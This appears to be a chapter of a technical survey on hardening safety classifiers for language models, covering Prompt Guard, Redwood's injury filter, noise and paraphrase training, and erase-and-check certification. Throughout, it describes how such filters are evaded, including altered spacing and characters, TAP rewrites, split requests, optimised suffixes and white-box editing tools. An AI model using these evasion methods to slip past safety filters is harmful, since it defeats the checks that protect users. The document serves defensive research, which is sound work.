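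Meta released the first Prompt Guard in July 2024. According to the model card on Microsoft Azure, it is a fine-tuned version of mDeBERTa-v3-base, a multilingual relative of BERT, with 86 million parameters in its layers and another 192 million in its table of token vectors. Each token takes 768 numbers, so the table holds about 250,000 tokens, eight times as many as BERT's. The larger vocabulary covers more languages but helps little with misspellings, since it still lacks most misspelled words.

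The 2024 model has three labels: "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak". "Injection" covers any out-of-place instruction to a language model, and "jailbreak" covers explicit attempts to override the model's instructions or safety training. The card's advice is to check web pages and other third-party text for both, but to check users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users are supposed to give instructions. Li and Liu found that the model blocked 73% of ordinary harmless texts, while Zhang and colleagues found that it blocked 0.6% of 805 everyday instructions. These results may differ so much because of which labels the researchers counted as blocks, since counting "injection" would greatly raise the false positive rate on text full of legitimate instructions.

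In Meta's own tests, Prompt Guard caught 99.9% of jailbreaks from the same sources as its training data, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a new English source, with 3.9% false positives, and 91.5% of machine-translated versions, with 5.3% false positives. On a harder set of injections hidden in documents, it caught 71.4%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models released alongside the filter, concludes that it "generalizes well to new distributions". The tests covered new sources and languages, but not deliberately altered characters. Within a month of the filter's release, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence found that simple changes to spacing and punctuation could get attacks past it, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024).

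Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025, in a version with 86 million parameters and a faster one with 22 million. The model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* covers both and describes changes to the labels, the training loss and the tokenizer.

Meta dropped the "injection" label because it had proved "too broad to be useful". The new models label a text "malicious" only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. This makes the task easier and should reduce false alarms, but the models are no longer meant to catch some attacks.

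The new loss adds a penalty based on a quantity called energy, computed from the raw scores $z_k$:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The softmax scores depend only on the difference between the raw scores, but energy also depends on their size. Raw scores of 3 for "benign" and 0 for "malicious" give a benign score of 0.95 and an energy of about −3. Raw scores of 13 and 10 give the same benign score but an energy of about −13. Meta penalises large negative energies on harmless training prompts, which discourages the network from fitting those prompts too closely. Meta does this to reduce false alarms on harmless text unlike the training data.

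Finally, Meta modified the tokenizer to resist inserted spaces and words broken into fragments. The card reports these results for the old and new models:

| | Prompt Guard (2024) | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| English jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| Chance that a random attack outscores a random harmless text, English | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
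| The same, several languages | 98.3% | 99.5% | 94.2% |
| AgentDojo attacks prevented at a 3% loss of utility | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Time for 512 tokens | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

The old model caught only 21.2% of attacks, even though it ranked attacks above harmless texts nearly as well as the new one. A small share of harmless texts must have received extremely high malicious scores, so a threshold high enough to let them through also let through most of the attacks. Meta credits the new loss function for the improvement. The benchmark is private and used different datasets from the training data.

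The card gives no separate score for altered text, and Meta introduced the new loss, the extra training data and the new tokenizer at the same time. Meta's numbers are good evidence that Prompt Guard 2 is a better detector overall, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the tokenizer fix works.

LlamaFirewall is a larger system that includes Prompt Guard 2. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news summary of the LlamaFirewall paper, reports that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 17.6% of the time without the system and 1.7% with it. But Chennabasappa and colleagues combine Prompt Guard 2 with a language model that audits the agent's reasoning, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the filter.

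Outside measurements of Prompt Guard 2 vary widely, even on unaltered text. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2* page reports a recall of 97.3% on one set of attacks and a false positive rate of 3.2% on NotInject, but an F1 of 0.24 on a dataset from Deepset. The narrower definition of an attack may partly explain this. (A later section covers the model's results on Shire and Kim's benchmark.) Meta tells developers to move to the new version, but the old one is evidently still popular, with about 4.5 million downloads listed on its Hugging Face page.

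### Attacks with correct spelling

Even with a perfect tokenizer, Prompt Guard would be open to attacks that use ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues tested the 2024 model against three automated adaptive methods. In one of them, TAP, a language model writes prompts and refines the more promising ones. Prompt Guard let through 93% of the TAP prompts and none from the other two methods.

TAP attacks succeeded against Prompt Guard and the guarded model together 14% of the time, the same rate as with no filter. The guarded model refused most of the prompts, and the few that Prompt Guard blocked did not change the success rate. Against the other two methods, the filter cut success from 49% and 91% to zero. The average pass rate across the three methods would be 31%, which is not representative of any of them.

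TAP's prompts may get past Prompt Guard because they are fluent text that a language model has tailored to each request, and they may contain few of the stock phrases the filter learned to detect. Results on fixed attacks fit this explanation. The filter stopped all 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet, which probably resemble its training data, but it let through 94% of prompts that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. It also let through all 315 prompts in Bengali, which is not among the eight languages in which Meta evaluated it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these failures come from overfitting to particular datasets. Correcting altered characters would not prevent any of them, though Prompt Guard 2 may do better than the 2024 model used in these experiments.

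### Four ways to defend against altered characters

The simplest defence is to normalise the text, or convert it to a standard form, before it reaches the tokenizer. A normaliser can replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, delete invisible symbols and standardise spacing. It runs almost instantly, and any alteration it fully reverses can't affect the filter's verdict. But the same characters have legitimate uses. A letter that looks Latin may be an ordinary part of a Russian or Greek word, Persian uses an invisible character in normal spelling, and the spaces at the start of a line matter in Python code. Developers can limit the damage by giving the normalised copy only to the filter and the original to the guarded model. Normalisation misses ordinary misspellings and any alteration its designers didn't think of.

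Spelling correction covers those misspellings, even when the word appeared in the classifier's training data only in its correct form. It had the best results in the experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, but it needs a vocabulary for every language and tends to change text that is already correct. When they tested BERT on recognising paraphrases, the recogniser that makes unknown words neutral cut accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, because it changed correctly spelled names. Spelling correction would presumably also change dialect spellings, slang and variable names in code.

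Replacing unknown words with a neutral word is also riskier in a safety filter than in a film review classifier. The unknown word might be the street name of a drug, and replacing it with "a" hides that evidence from the filter while the guarded model still receives the original word. The developer could treat unknown words as suspicious instead, but the filter would then block messages from people who write in dialect or in a language the recogniser doesn't cover.

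A classifier can also read individual characters instead of word fragments. It needs no fixed list of words, which suits rare languages and unusual names, and a misspelling changes only a small part of its input. But it also lets an attacker create as many distinct inputs as possible. The character-level network that Pruthi and colleagues tested fell from 70.3% accuracy to 32.6% after one edit and 14.0% after two. That network was small and had no pre-training, so a modern character-level encoder might do considerably better. It would still have to process several times as many units per message, and the extra compute matters for a filter that runs on every message.

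The remaining approach is to train the classifier on altered text. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, distinguishes between adding altered examples to the training data and building the worst-case alteration into the loss. Neither requires an extra step when the filter runs. Adding examples did little to protect BERT in 2019, as the table of defences shows. The classifier learned the misspellings in its training set, but this didn't help against attacks on other words.

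A more recent attempt went better. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, trained a small decoder guard for Russian and English with eight kinds of alteration. They altered harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which matters because a guard that only meets misspellings in attacks could learn that bad spelling is itself a sign of an attack. On altered Russian requests, the guard missed 13% of harmful texts, compared with 5% of unaltered ones, and its false positive rate rose from 2% to 13%. (Three larger guards had a better F1 on the same altered requests.)

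The false alarm rate was highest, at 26%, for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. This is an easy mistake for anyone who switches between Russian and English, and Oblakov and colleagues had included it in the training data. Their tests used a fixed list of alterations, five of which also appeared in training, and did not include an attacker who adapts to the guard. The results are therefore better evidence of how the guard handles messy everyday text than of how it would handle someone trying to evade it.

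Developers can combine these defences, for example by running the filter on both the original text and a normalised copy and blocking the message if either is flagged. This catches attacks that the filter detects in only one version, including those that a poor normaliser would hide. But it also produces more false alarms, as scanning a long text in segments does, and the extra blocked messages are likely to come disproportionately from people whose spelling or script the normaliser handles badly.

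## Redwood's injury filter: training on paraphrases and human attacks

Developers can't list every rewording of a harmful message in advance, as they can with common misspellings. They usually turn to adversarial training, in which they search for texts that fool the classifier, add them to the training data with the correct labels, retrain, and repeat. But rewording a sentence can change its meaning, so someone has to check that the new text is still harmful, which is why much of this work has relied on people.

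### Offensive messages that got past BERT

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, fine-tuned BERT to recognise offensive Wikipedia comments, then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They collected 1,000 successful attacks, retrained the classifier on most of them, and repeated this for three rounds. Workers could score up to five points, with two attempts at each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

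For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained profanity, against 1% to 3% of the attacks, which relied more on negation, figurative language and knowledge of the world. A classifier trained on the ordinary messages caught 8% of the third round's test attacks. Training on attacks raised this to 50%, but the training data included 800 attacks from that same round. Attack training also caused more false alarms on Wikipedia comments, where precision fell from 85% to 71%.

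In a fourth round, workers continued a conversation instead of writing a single message, and their average score rose to 2.89. An encouraging reply is harmless on its own but cruel if the other person has just asked whether to hurt themselves, and the classifier read only the reply. Three rounds of training had made the classifier better at the single-message task, but the conversation task gave workers new ways to fool it.

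### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, wanted to get much closer to zero failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless task as a stand-in for situations where a single mistake by an AI system could be catastrophic. A generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on fan fiction, reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The filter has to remove any continuation in which a character gets hurt.

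The filter is a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 304 million parameters. Its definition of "injury" is broad, which later caused problems. It covers anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A continuation also counts if it reveals that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have thought.

Ziegler and colleagues first trained a baseline filter on story excerpts with machine-written continuations, selected to contain more injuries than usual. They then attacked it in three ways and had people label all of the resulting texts.

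| Source of training texts | Number | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story excerpts | 166,210 | 10% |
| Manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% |
| Machine paraphrases of manual attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

In the manual round, contractors wrote excerpts from scratch and could see the filter's score as they worked. They could submit a text if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury.

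In the paraphrase round, the language model GPT-3 rewrote the manual attacks, changing names and details while trying to keep the injury. Ziegler and colleagues discarded the paraphrases that the filter caught and sent the rest to human labellers, who found an injury in only about a fifth of them. This was partly because many of the original attacks had no injury either. Paraphrases that had lost the injury were also more likely to pass the filter, so they were overrepresented among those the labellers saw. Counting every paraphrase that passed as a successful attack would greatly exaggerate the filter's weakness.

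An attempt to train a language model as the attacker failed for the same reason. Ziegler and colleagues rewarded the model for writing texts on which two classifiers disagreed, but these disagreements were often false alarms by one classifier rather than misses by the other. Reliably telling the two apart would have required a better filter than the one under attack.

In the last round, contractors rewrote excerpts that already contained an injury, using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements. The tool requires access to the filter's weights, so this is a white-box attack. In one documented session, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes.

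Ziegler and colleagues then trained four final filters: the baseline and three more, each adding the attack texts from one more round. Because more training data usually helps regardless of content, they removed one ordinary excerpt for every attack text they added, which kept each filter's training set at 166,210 texts. Attack texts made up about 11% of the last filter's data. Any difference between the filters should therefore come from the kind of data, not the amount.

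### Setting the threshold by the quality of the stories

A very strict filter would make the stories worse if it rejected most of the good continuations. Ziegler and colleagues measured this by asking people which was better, a continuation from the filtered generator or one from the unfiltered generator. Ties counted as half a win, so a 50% preference rate for the filtered generator means the filter did not make the stories worse. They chose the lowest threshold that kept the rate above 48%, allowing for sampling error.

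The thresholds were about 0.002, so the filters reject a continuation with an injury score of just 0.003. The table shows the filters' results on 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| Training data | Injurious texts missed | Harmless texts rejected | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With manual attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases too | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
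| With tool-assisted rewrites too | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The baseline was already so good on ordinary text that the test could not show an improvement. Two misses in 2,447 is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.3%, so the filters could differ by a lot without the test revealing it. Adversarial training at least did no visible harm here, unlike in the experiments by Dinan and colleagues. Most of the manual attacks and paraphrases turned out to be harmless, and these near misses may have taught the filter not to reject everything that resembles an attack. (A later section covers training with harmless look-alikes in its own right.)

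When people attacked the filters again, the final filter took about twice as long to fool as the baseline. Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a text that fooled the baseline and 26 minutes for the final filter. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues didn't tell contractors which filter they were attacking, and other people checked that the tool-assisted rewrites really contained injuries. The doubling is therefore fairly solid evidence of a real effect, although the 44-minute estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 31 to 67 minutes.

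Attacks that worked on the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Adversarial training had apparently fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones, and the contractors were finding weaknesses that had been there from the start.

### Why people still found failures within the hour

The filter missed only two of 2,447 injuries in the ordinary test, yet a contractor could get an injury past it in under half an hour. The ordinary test used continuations that the generator produced. Suppose the filter fails on a sentence that the generator would produce once in a billion tries. The chance that this sentence appears among 100,033 test texts is about 1 in 10,000, so the test will almost certainly miss the failure. An attacker can write the sentence directly, however rarely the generator would produce it.

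Searching for failures with the tool is also much faster than sampling outputs. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 33,000 outputs of the generator with the baseline filter contains an injury. At ten seconds per output, someone reading them would take about 90 hours to find the first failure, while a contractor with the tool took 13 minutes.

Many of the attacks the contractors found were mild, though. Most of those against the final filter only implied an injury. One researcher rated ten attacks on each filter, without knowing which filter was which, and found that they became less serious as training went on. The few misses in the ordinary test were also mostly borderline. One only suggested that a character had died at some point in the past.

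A member of the research team had a more worrying result. Using the same tool, the researcher took about an hour to get a continuation past the filter in which a character plainly dies, followed by irrelevant military detail in the same sentence. The paper doesn't explain why this worked, but the added words may have lowered the score, as "recipe" did in the toy classifier described earlier. The researcher used different tactics from the contractors, so the filter had never trained on anything like it. Both measurements of attack time came from contractors, so they probably overstate how hard the filter was to break for someone with new ideas.

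### A generator can try again

A filter that rejects a quarter of all harmless text would be useless in most settings, but it worked in Redwood's because the generator could retry up to 100 times. The filters rejected 50% to 60% of the generator's continuations, so it needed two to two and a half attempts on average. The reader never sees the rejected continuations, and a story can usually go on in many equally good ways. In *17*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Filan (2022) asked Ziegler whether so strict a filter would also work for tasks with fewer good answers. Ziegler guessed that it would significantly reduce quality.

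A chatbot user sends one message, and the filter can't sample a replacement for it. In the earlier example of a million messages containing 1,000 attacks, a filter this strict would block about 250,000 harmless messages, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. A chatbot could let blocked users rephrase, but this would make harmless users do extra work and give attackers another try. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about text messages, because a false alarm hides a message the recipient was expecting, while a miss only lets through one more spam message.

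Trying again has a cost even for a generator, because every rejected injury is followed by another chance for the filter to make a mistake. Suppose that a share $h$ of the generator's continuations for some story contain an injury, and that the filter misses a share $m$ of injuries and rejects a share $b$ of harmless continuations. If the generator keeps going until the filter accepts something, the probability that the accepted continuation contains an injury is

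$$\frac{hm}{hm + (1-h)(1-b)}$$

With $m = 2/2447$ and $b = 0.25$, the result is about 1 in 37,000 for an average story, where $h$ is 2.4%, and about 1 in 100 for a scene so violent that 90% of continuations contain an injury. This assumes that the filter is equally good on both, which it may not be. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for the effect by giving more weight to stories where the filter rejects a lot. They estimated 1 in 45,000 for the final filter and 1 in 33,000 for the baseline, but the error margins are far too wide to show a difference.

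An attacker who can choose the opening of the story would choose one with a high $h$. A chatbot that tries again whenever its output filter rejects a draft has a similar problem. If the user has asked for something harmful and the model is inclined to comply, most of its drafts will be harmful, and rejecting them mainly gives the filter more chances to miss one.

### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood later concluded that it had presented the project too positively. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and the result fell well short. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing", because adversarial training had not measurably improved reliability on ordinary text and the gains against attacks were smaller than the team had hoped.

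Two follow-up checks made the results look even weaker. A Redwood researcher took about 40 minutes to produce another blatant failure, which scored 0.001, well below the classifier's threshold of about 0.002. The team also tested the classifier on tool-assisted rewrites that it had not trained on. Most such rewrites contain injuries, but a threshold of 0.5 would have let through more than 99% of them. At its real threshold, the classifier caught nearly all the injurious ones. Training had evidently raised their scores just enough to exceed a very low threshold, which falls short of recognising the injuries.

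Redwood suspected that the filter had partly learned the style of the attacks. Text edited word by word to lower a score tends to read oddly, and a filter can learn to flag odd text without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. This would explain why the measured attack times doubled while blatant failures remained easy to find. It doesn't fully explain the results, because unassisted attacks, which have less of that style, also became harder. But the contractors tended to reuse a handful of tactics, so those attacks may also have resembled the training data.

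The team also blamed its own choices. It had updated the filter only once while collecting tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could repeat a trick long after it first worked. It had asked them to aim for the lowest possible score, which rewarded borderline injuries over serious ones, and the broad definition of injury made this worse. Ziegler told Filan it would have been better to define a narrow set of true catastrophes and train the filter to reject a wider set of cases around them, leaving a margin of safety. The team also mistakenly trained the generator on only the start of an alphabetical archive, so the stories leaned heavily towards fan fiction about the teenage spy Alex Rider. The near-perfect score on ordinary text therefore covers a rather narrow range of injuries.

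Because of these problems, Redwood did not treat the project as strong evidence that adversarial training fails. The method could well work better with more rounds, more varied attackers and a larger model. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to make far fewer mistakes, but thought they would still face much the same problem, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

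### Replacing people with random words

Collecting attacks from people is slow and expensive. In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) made training examples much more cheaply by adding random words, or a mixture of words and punctuation, to the end of ordinary training conversations, both safe and unsafe. The additions are meaningless, so each text keeps its label and nobody has to check it. Their filter, Adversarial Prompt Shield, is a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters.

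Without this training, adding ten random words lowered the filter's average F1 over seven test sets from 77.1 to 52.6. A version trained on random words scored 75.2 on clean text and 74.2 on noisy text. The protection was nearly complete, but the test used the same kind of noise as the training.

Kim and colleagues ran a harder test with optimised suffixes, which are strings that a program builds to make a particular language model comply with harmful requests. They placed several versions of the filter in front of three small language models and counted an attack as successful if it passed the filter and the model did not refuse.

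| Filter | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| No noise in training | 67.0% | 51.7% | 43.5% |
| Trained with ten random words | 61.3% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| Trained with ten words or punctuation marks | 48.5% | 38.5% | 26.3% |
| Trained with twenty words or punctuation marks | 40.0% | 28.0% | 24.8% |

The noise training helped even though the filter had not been trained on optimised suffixes. It helped most when the noise was as long as the suffixes and, like them, included punctuation. Kim and colleagues also conclude that the method works well when the noise resembles the attack. The program optimised the suffixes only to fool the language models, so an attacker who also targeted the filter would presumably do better than the last row suggests.

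The noise training also made the filter weaker against plain harmful requests with nothing added. On these, attacks on Falcon succeeded 9.6% of the time with the filter that had no noise training and 20% to 23% of the time with the others. All of these success rates are approximate, because a program identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. When Kim and colleagues read 100 of Vicuna's answers themselves, they changed the verdict on about 27.

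### Machine paraphrases without labels

Random words leave the wording of the harmful request unchanged, so training a filter to handle rewording requires paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found a way to use them without human labels. They tested six guards that judge a model's replies, all of them decoders rather than encoders. A small language model paraphrased each reply and then checked that the paraphrase kept the meaning. Depending on the guard, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the replies it had confidently called unsafe, but for fewer than 1% of those it had confidently called safe. Three of the rates for unsafe replies are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that this group was small. Some of the changed verdicts may also be correct, because the small model checked its own paraphrases and may have missed changes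 in meaning, as Redwood's experience with GPT-3 would suggest.

Their training method gives all the paraphrases of a reply a common target score $\hat{p}$ and penalises each score $p_i$ for its distance from it:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The choice of target matters, because a guard that calls everything safe is perfectly consistent. Using the average score as the target pushed the guards towards "safe" verdicts and lowered their accuracy on a separate benchmark. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that usually leans towards "unsafe". With this target, the average rate of changed verdicts fell for all six guards (from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard 3), and accuracy rose slightly for five.

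Results were more mixed on styles not included in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. In the larger Llama Guard 3, the share of verdicts that changed fell from 58% to 37% for unsafe replies but rose from 6% to 10% for safe ones. In the larger version of IBM's Granite Guardian, it fell from 20% to 17% for unsafe replies and rose from 19% to 27% for safe ones. After training, the guards kept more of their "unsafe" verdicts in unfamiliar styles but were more likely to flag a safe reply because of its style.

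### How far the protection carries over

Salman and colleagues tested a BERT spam filter on nine kinds of altered text. They trained one version on all nine and another on only two, inserted characters and invisible characters. The second version came within 2.3 percentage points of the first on five kinds of visible spelling change that it had not been trained on. On look-alike letters from other alphabets, which were also new to it, it caught 79.7% of spam, compared with 99.5% for the first version and 41.3% for a filter with no adversarial training.

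So the narrower training still closed about two thirds of the gap on an unfamiliar kind of attack. This is more encouraging than the experiments with misspelled film reviews, where training on altered text barely helped BERT. But Salman and colleagues prepared their altered messages in advance, whereas the film review attacker searched for the most damaging edit to each review.

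## Erase-and-check: a guarantee against added text

Training on attacks can make a filter harder to fool, but it gives no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) sought a guarantee against all attacks that add text to a harmful request but leave the request itself unchanged, as the optimised suffixes in the previous section do. They call their method erase-and-check and describe it as the first defence against adversarial prompts with a provable guarantee.

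### The algorithm and its proof

Erase-and-check is a wrapper around a base filter, which can be any program that labels a text harmful or harmless. In the simplest version, the attacker may add text only at the end of the request. The operator chooses $d$, the maximum number of tokens to erase. The wrapper runs the base filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$. If the base filter flags any of these texts, the wrapper blocks the message.

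Suppose an attacker adds six tokens to a harmful request of 14 tokens, and $d$ is 10. When the wrapper has erased six tokens, the original request remains. If the base filter flags that request, the wrapper blocks the message, whatever six tokens the attacker added.

That is essentially the whole proof. Let $h(P)$ be 1 if the base filter flags the text $P$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\text{EC}(P)$ be the same for the wrapper. If the attacker adds a text $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens, one of the remainders is $P$, so $\text{EC}(P+\alpha)$ is at least $h(P)$. Averaging over a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests gives the theorem:

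$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[\text{EC}(P+\alpha)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[h(P)\big] \qquad \text{for all } |\alpha|\le d$$

The wrapper therefore blocks at least as large a share of harmful requests under attack as the base filter flags without the added text. Because the inequality holds for each request separately, it holds even if the attacker picks the worst possible addition for every request. In the terms of the first section, the adversarial error on harmful requests can't exceed the base filter's ordinary false negative rate.

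An operator can calculate this guarantee without running any attacks, by testing the base filter on plain harmful requests. The guarantee also covers far more additions than any experiment could test. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ additions of 20 tokens, and 21 checks per message cover all of them.

The rule of blocking on a single flag works because the guarantee only has to hold in one direction. Kumar and colleagues argue that hardly anyone would add text to a harmless message to get it blocked. If the wrapper instead went by the majority of its checks, it could guarantee detection only for additions of up to half of $d$. (A later section covers guarantees that do use voting, over randomly deleted text.)

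### Three settings and the number of checks

The same proof works when the attacker can add text elsewhere, as long as the wrapper tries every erasure that might undo the addition. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere, the wrapper has to erase every run of up to $d$ neighbouring tokens. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through the request, it has to erase every possible set of up to $d$ tokens. For a message that is 20 tokens long when it reaches the filter, and $d = 3$, the scattered setting requires

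$$\binom{20}{0}+\binom{20}{1}+\binom{20}{2}+\binom{20}{3} = 1+20+190+1{,}140 = 1{,}351$$

checks. Raising $d$ to 6 adds another 4,845, 15,504 and 38,760.

| Where the attacker may add text | Checks at d = 3 | Checks at d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 7 |
| One block anywhere | 58 | 106 |
| Scattered tokens | 1,351 | 60,460 |

The number of checks in the first row doesn't depend on the length of the message, but in the other two rows it does. For a 500-token message and $d = 3$, the scattered setting takes about 20.8 million checks. Kumar and colleagues knew of no actual attack that scattered its tokens this way, but included the setting to show that the method could handle new threats. They also extended the method to several inserted blocks, where the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

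### DistilBERT against Llama 2

Kumar and colleagues tried two base filters, Llama 2 and a fine-tuned DistilBERT. They asked Llama 2, a general language model from Meta, whether each text was harmful. Their harmful texts were the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and their harmless texts were 520 prompts generated with ChatGPT. They trained DistilBERT on 400 texts of each kind and kept 120 of each for testing.

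Erasing produces many sentence fragments, which a base filter may never have been trained on. DistilBERT's training data therefore also included trimmed versions of the harmless prompts, labelled harmless. Llama 2's instructions were to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was unclear or incomplete.

| | DistilBERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests certified | 100% of 120 | 92% of 520 |
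| Harmless prompts passed, text added at the end | at least 98% | at least 97% |
| Longest single block tested | 30 tokens | 12 tokens |
| Most scattered tokens tested | 6 | 3 |

The certified shares are the same in all three settings, because they depend only on how the base filter treats plain requests. The small encoder was better on every row and up to 40 times faster. Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens with Llama 2 because its accuracy and running time had become much worse by then.

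For scattered tokens, even DistilBERT soon became too slow, although Kumar and colleagues ran it on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU:

| Most tokens erased | Harmless prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

The wrapper can stop as soon as the base filter flags something, so people who send harmless messages wait the full 28 seconds.

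Checking for a single inserted block was much faster, taking 0.28 seconds with up to 10 erased tokens and 0.30 seconds with up to 20 or 30. The time barely rose because the harmless prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, so raising the limit beyond 14 mostly left nothing more to erase. These timings imply roughly three milliseconds per check. At that rate, checking a 500-token message for one block of up to 20 tokens would take about half a minute, and checking it for three scattered tokens would take about 17 hours. Running the checks in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

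### The unprotected filter and the cheaper versions

Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter without erase-and-check, using a white-box search for suffixes that lower its harmful score. The filter caught every harmful request in the test set when there was no attack, but none once the search could add 12 tokens. Random words also hurt the DistilBERT filter that Kim and colleagues trained, but much less. A perfect score on plain requests was evidently no sign of robustness, though erase-and-check bases its guarantee on that same score.

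Kumar and colleagues also built three versions that need less computation but carry no guarantee. RandEC checks a random sample of the remainders. GreedyEC repeatedly erases the token whose removal most raises the harmful score. GradEC uses the network's gradients to choose what to erase. The table shows how well they did against suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

| Version | Setting | Attacks caught | Seconds per prompt |
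|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | 30% of remainders | over 90% | under 0.03 |
| GreedyEC | 9 rounds | over 94% | under 0.06 |
| GradEC | 100 steps | 76% | under 0.4 |

RandEC does better than the proof would suggest. For a 20-token suffix and a limit of 20, only one remainder is the original request, and a 30% sample includes it only 30% of the time. Most detections must therefore come from remainders that still contain part of the suffix, so these suffixes stop working when they lose a few tokens. The tests were static, because the search for suffixes targeted only the bare filter. An attacker who knew about RandEC could look for suffixes that still work after trimming, which the full wrapper would catch but RandEC might miss.

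The versions meant to reduce computation also don't always do so. On a 34-token message, nine rounds of GreedyEC take 270 checks, while the full wrapper needs 21 to cover a 20-token suffix. GreedyEC makes more sense when the operator doesn't know where the added text will be, since it works the same way in all three settings.

### The guarantee is only as good as the base filter

The theorem compares the wrapper with the base filter, so it gives no guarantee for harmful requests that the base filter misses even without added text. Llama 2, used as the base filter, missed 8% of the requests in AdvBench. Kumar and colleagues ran it on 60,000 random draws from the 520 requests to average out the randomness in its answers, but repeated draws don't add variety to the requests.

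DistilBERT's 100% comes from only 120 requests. A filter that misses 2.5% of such requests would still catch all 120 about one time in 20, so the true certified share could plausibly be as low as 97.5%.

I worry more about how alike the texts are. The AdvBench requests are mostly one-line commands to produce something harmful, and the harmless prompts are mostly general-knowledge questions about topics such as solar energy or Marie Curie. A classifier could tell them apart by topic and phrasing without learning much about harm. The training and test requests also come from the same collection. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists AdvBench among many such collections that contain duplicates, and a request that appeared in both the training and test sets would make the test easier still. The theorem holds for any collection of requests, but the 100% figure applies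 only to requests like these. An operator would have to measure the base filter's recall again on harmful requests from their own setting, and the guarantee would be weaker if that recall were lower.

Chao and colleagues give an example of an inherited mistake. They put erase-and-check in front of several language models, with Llama Guard as the base filter and a limit of 20 tokens, and replayed attacks that had worked on the undefended models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training.

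| Kind of attack | No defence | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 80% | 17% |
| Rewrites by an attacking language model | 69% | 0% |
| Popular role-play template | 90% | 1% |
| Template plus optimised suffix | 89% | 24% |

The theorem covers the kind of attack in the first row, yet 17% of those attacks still succeeded. If the suffixes had their usual length of 20 tokens, the successful attacks should all have used requests that Llama Guard would have let through without a suffix. A much simpler defence, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, cut the success rate of the same attack to 3%. It could do better here because the theorem guarantees only a minimum level of protection, which was low in this case. However, the simpler defence has no comparable guarantee and did almost nothing against the other three attacks.

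### More checks mean more false alarms

False alarms add up over the remainders of a message, as they do over the segments of a long document. If the base filter wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the wrapper with $k$ checks blocks a harmless message with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If errors were independent across checks, a base filter that wrongly flags one text in 1,000 would give the wrapper a false positive rate of about 2% with 21 checks, 74% with 1,351 and practically 100% with 60,460. Keeping that rate at 1% with 60,460 checks would require a base filter that wrongly flags about one text in six million.

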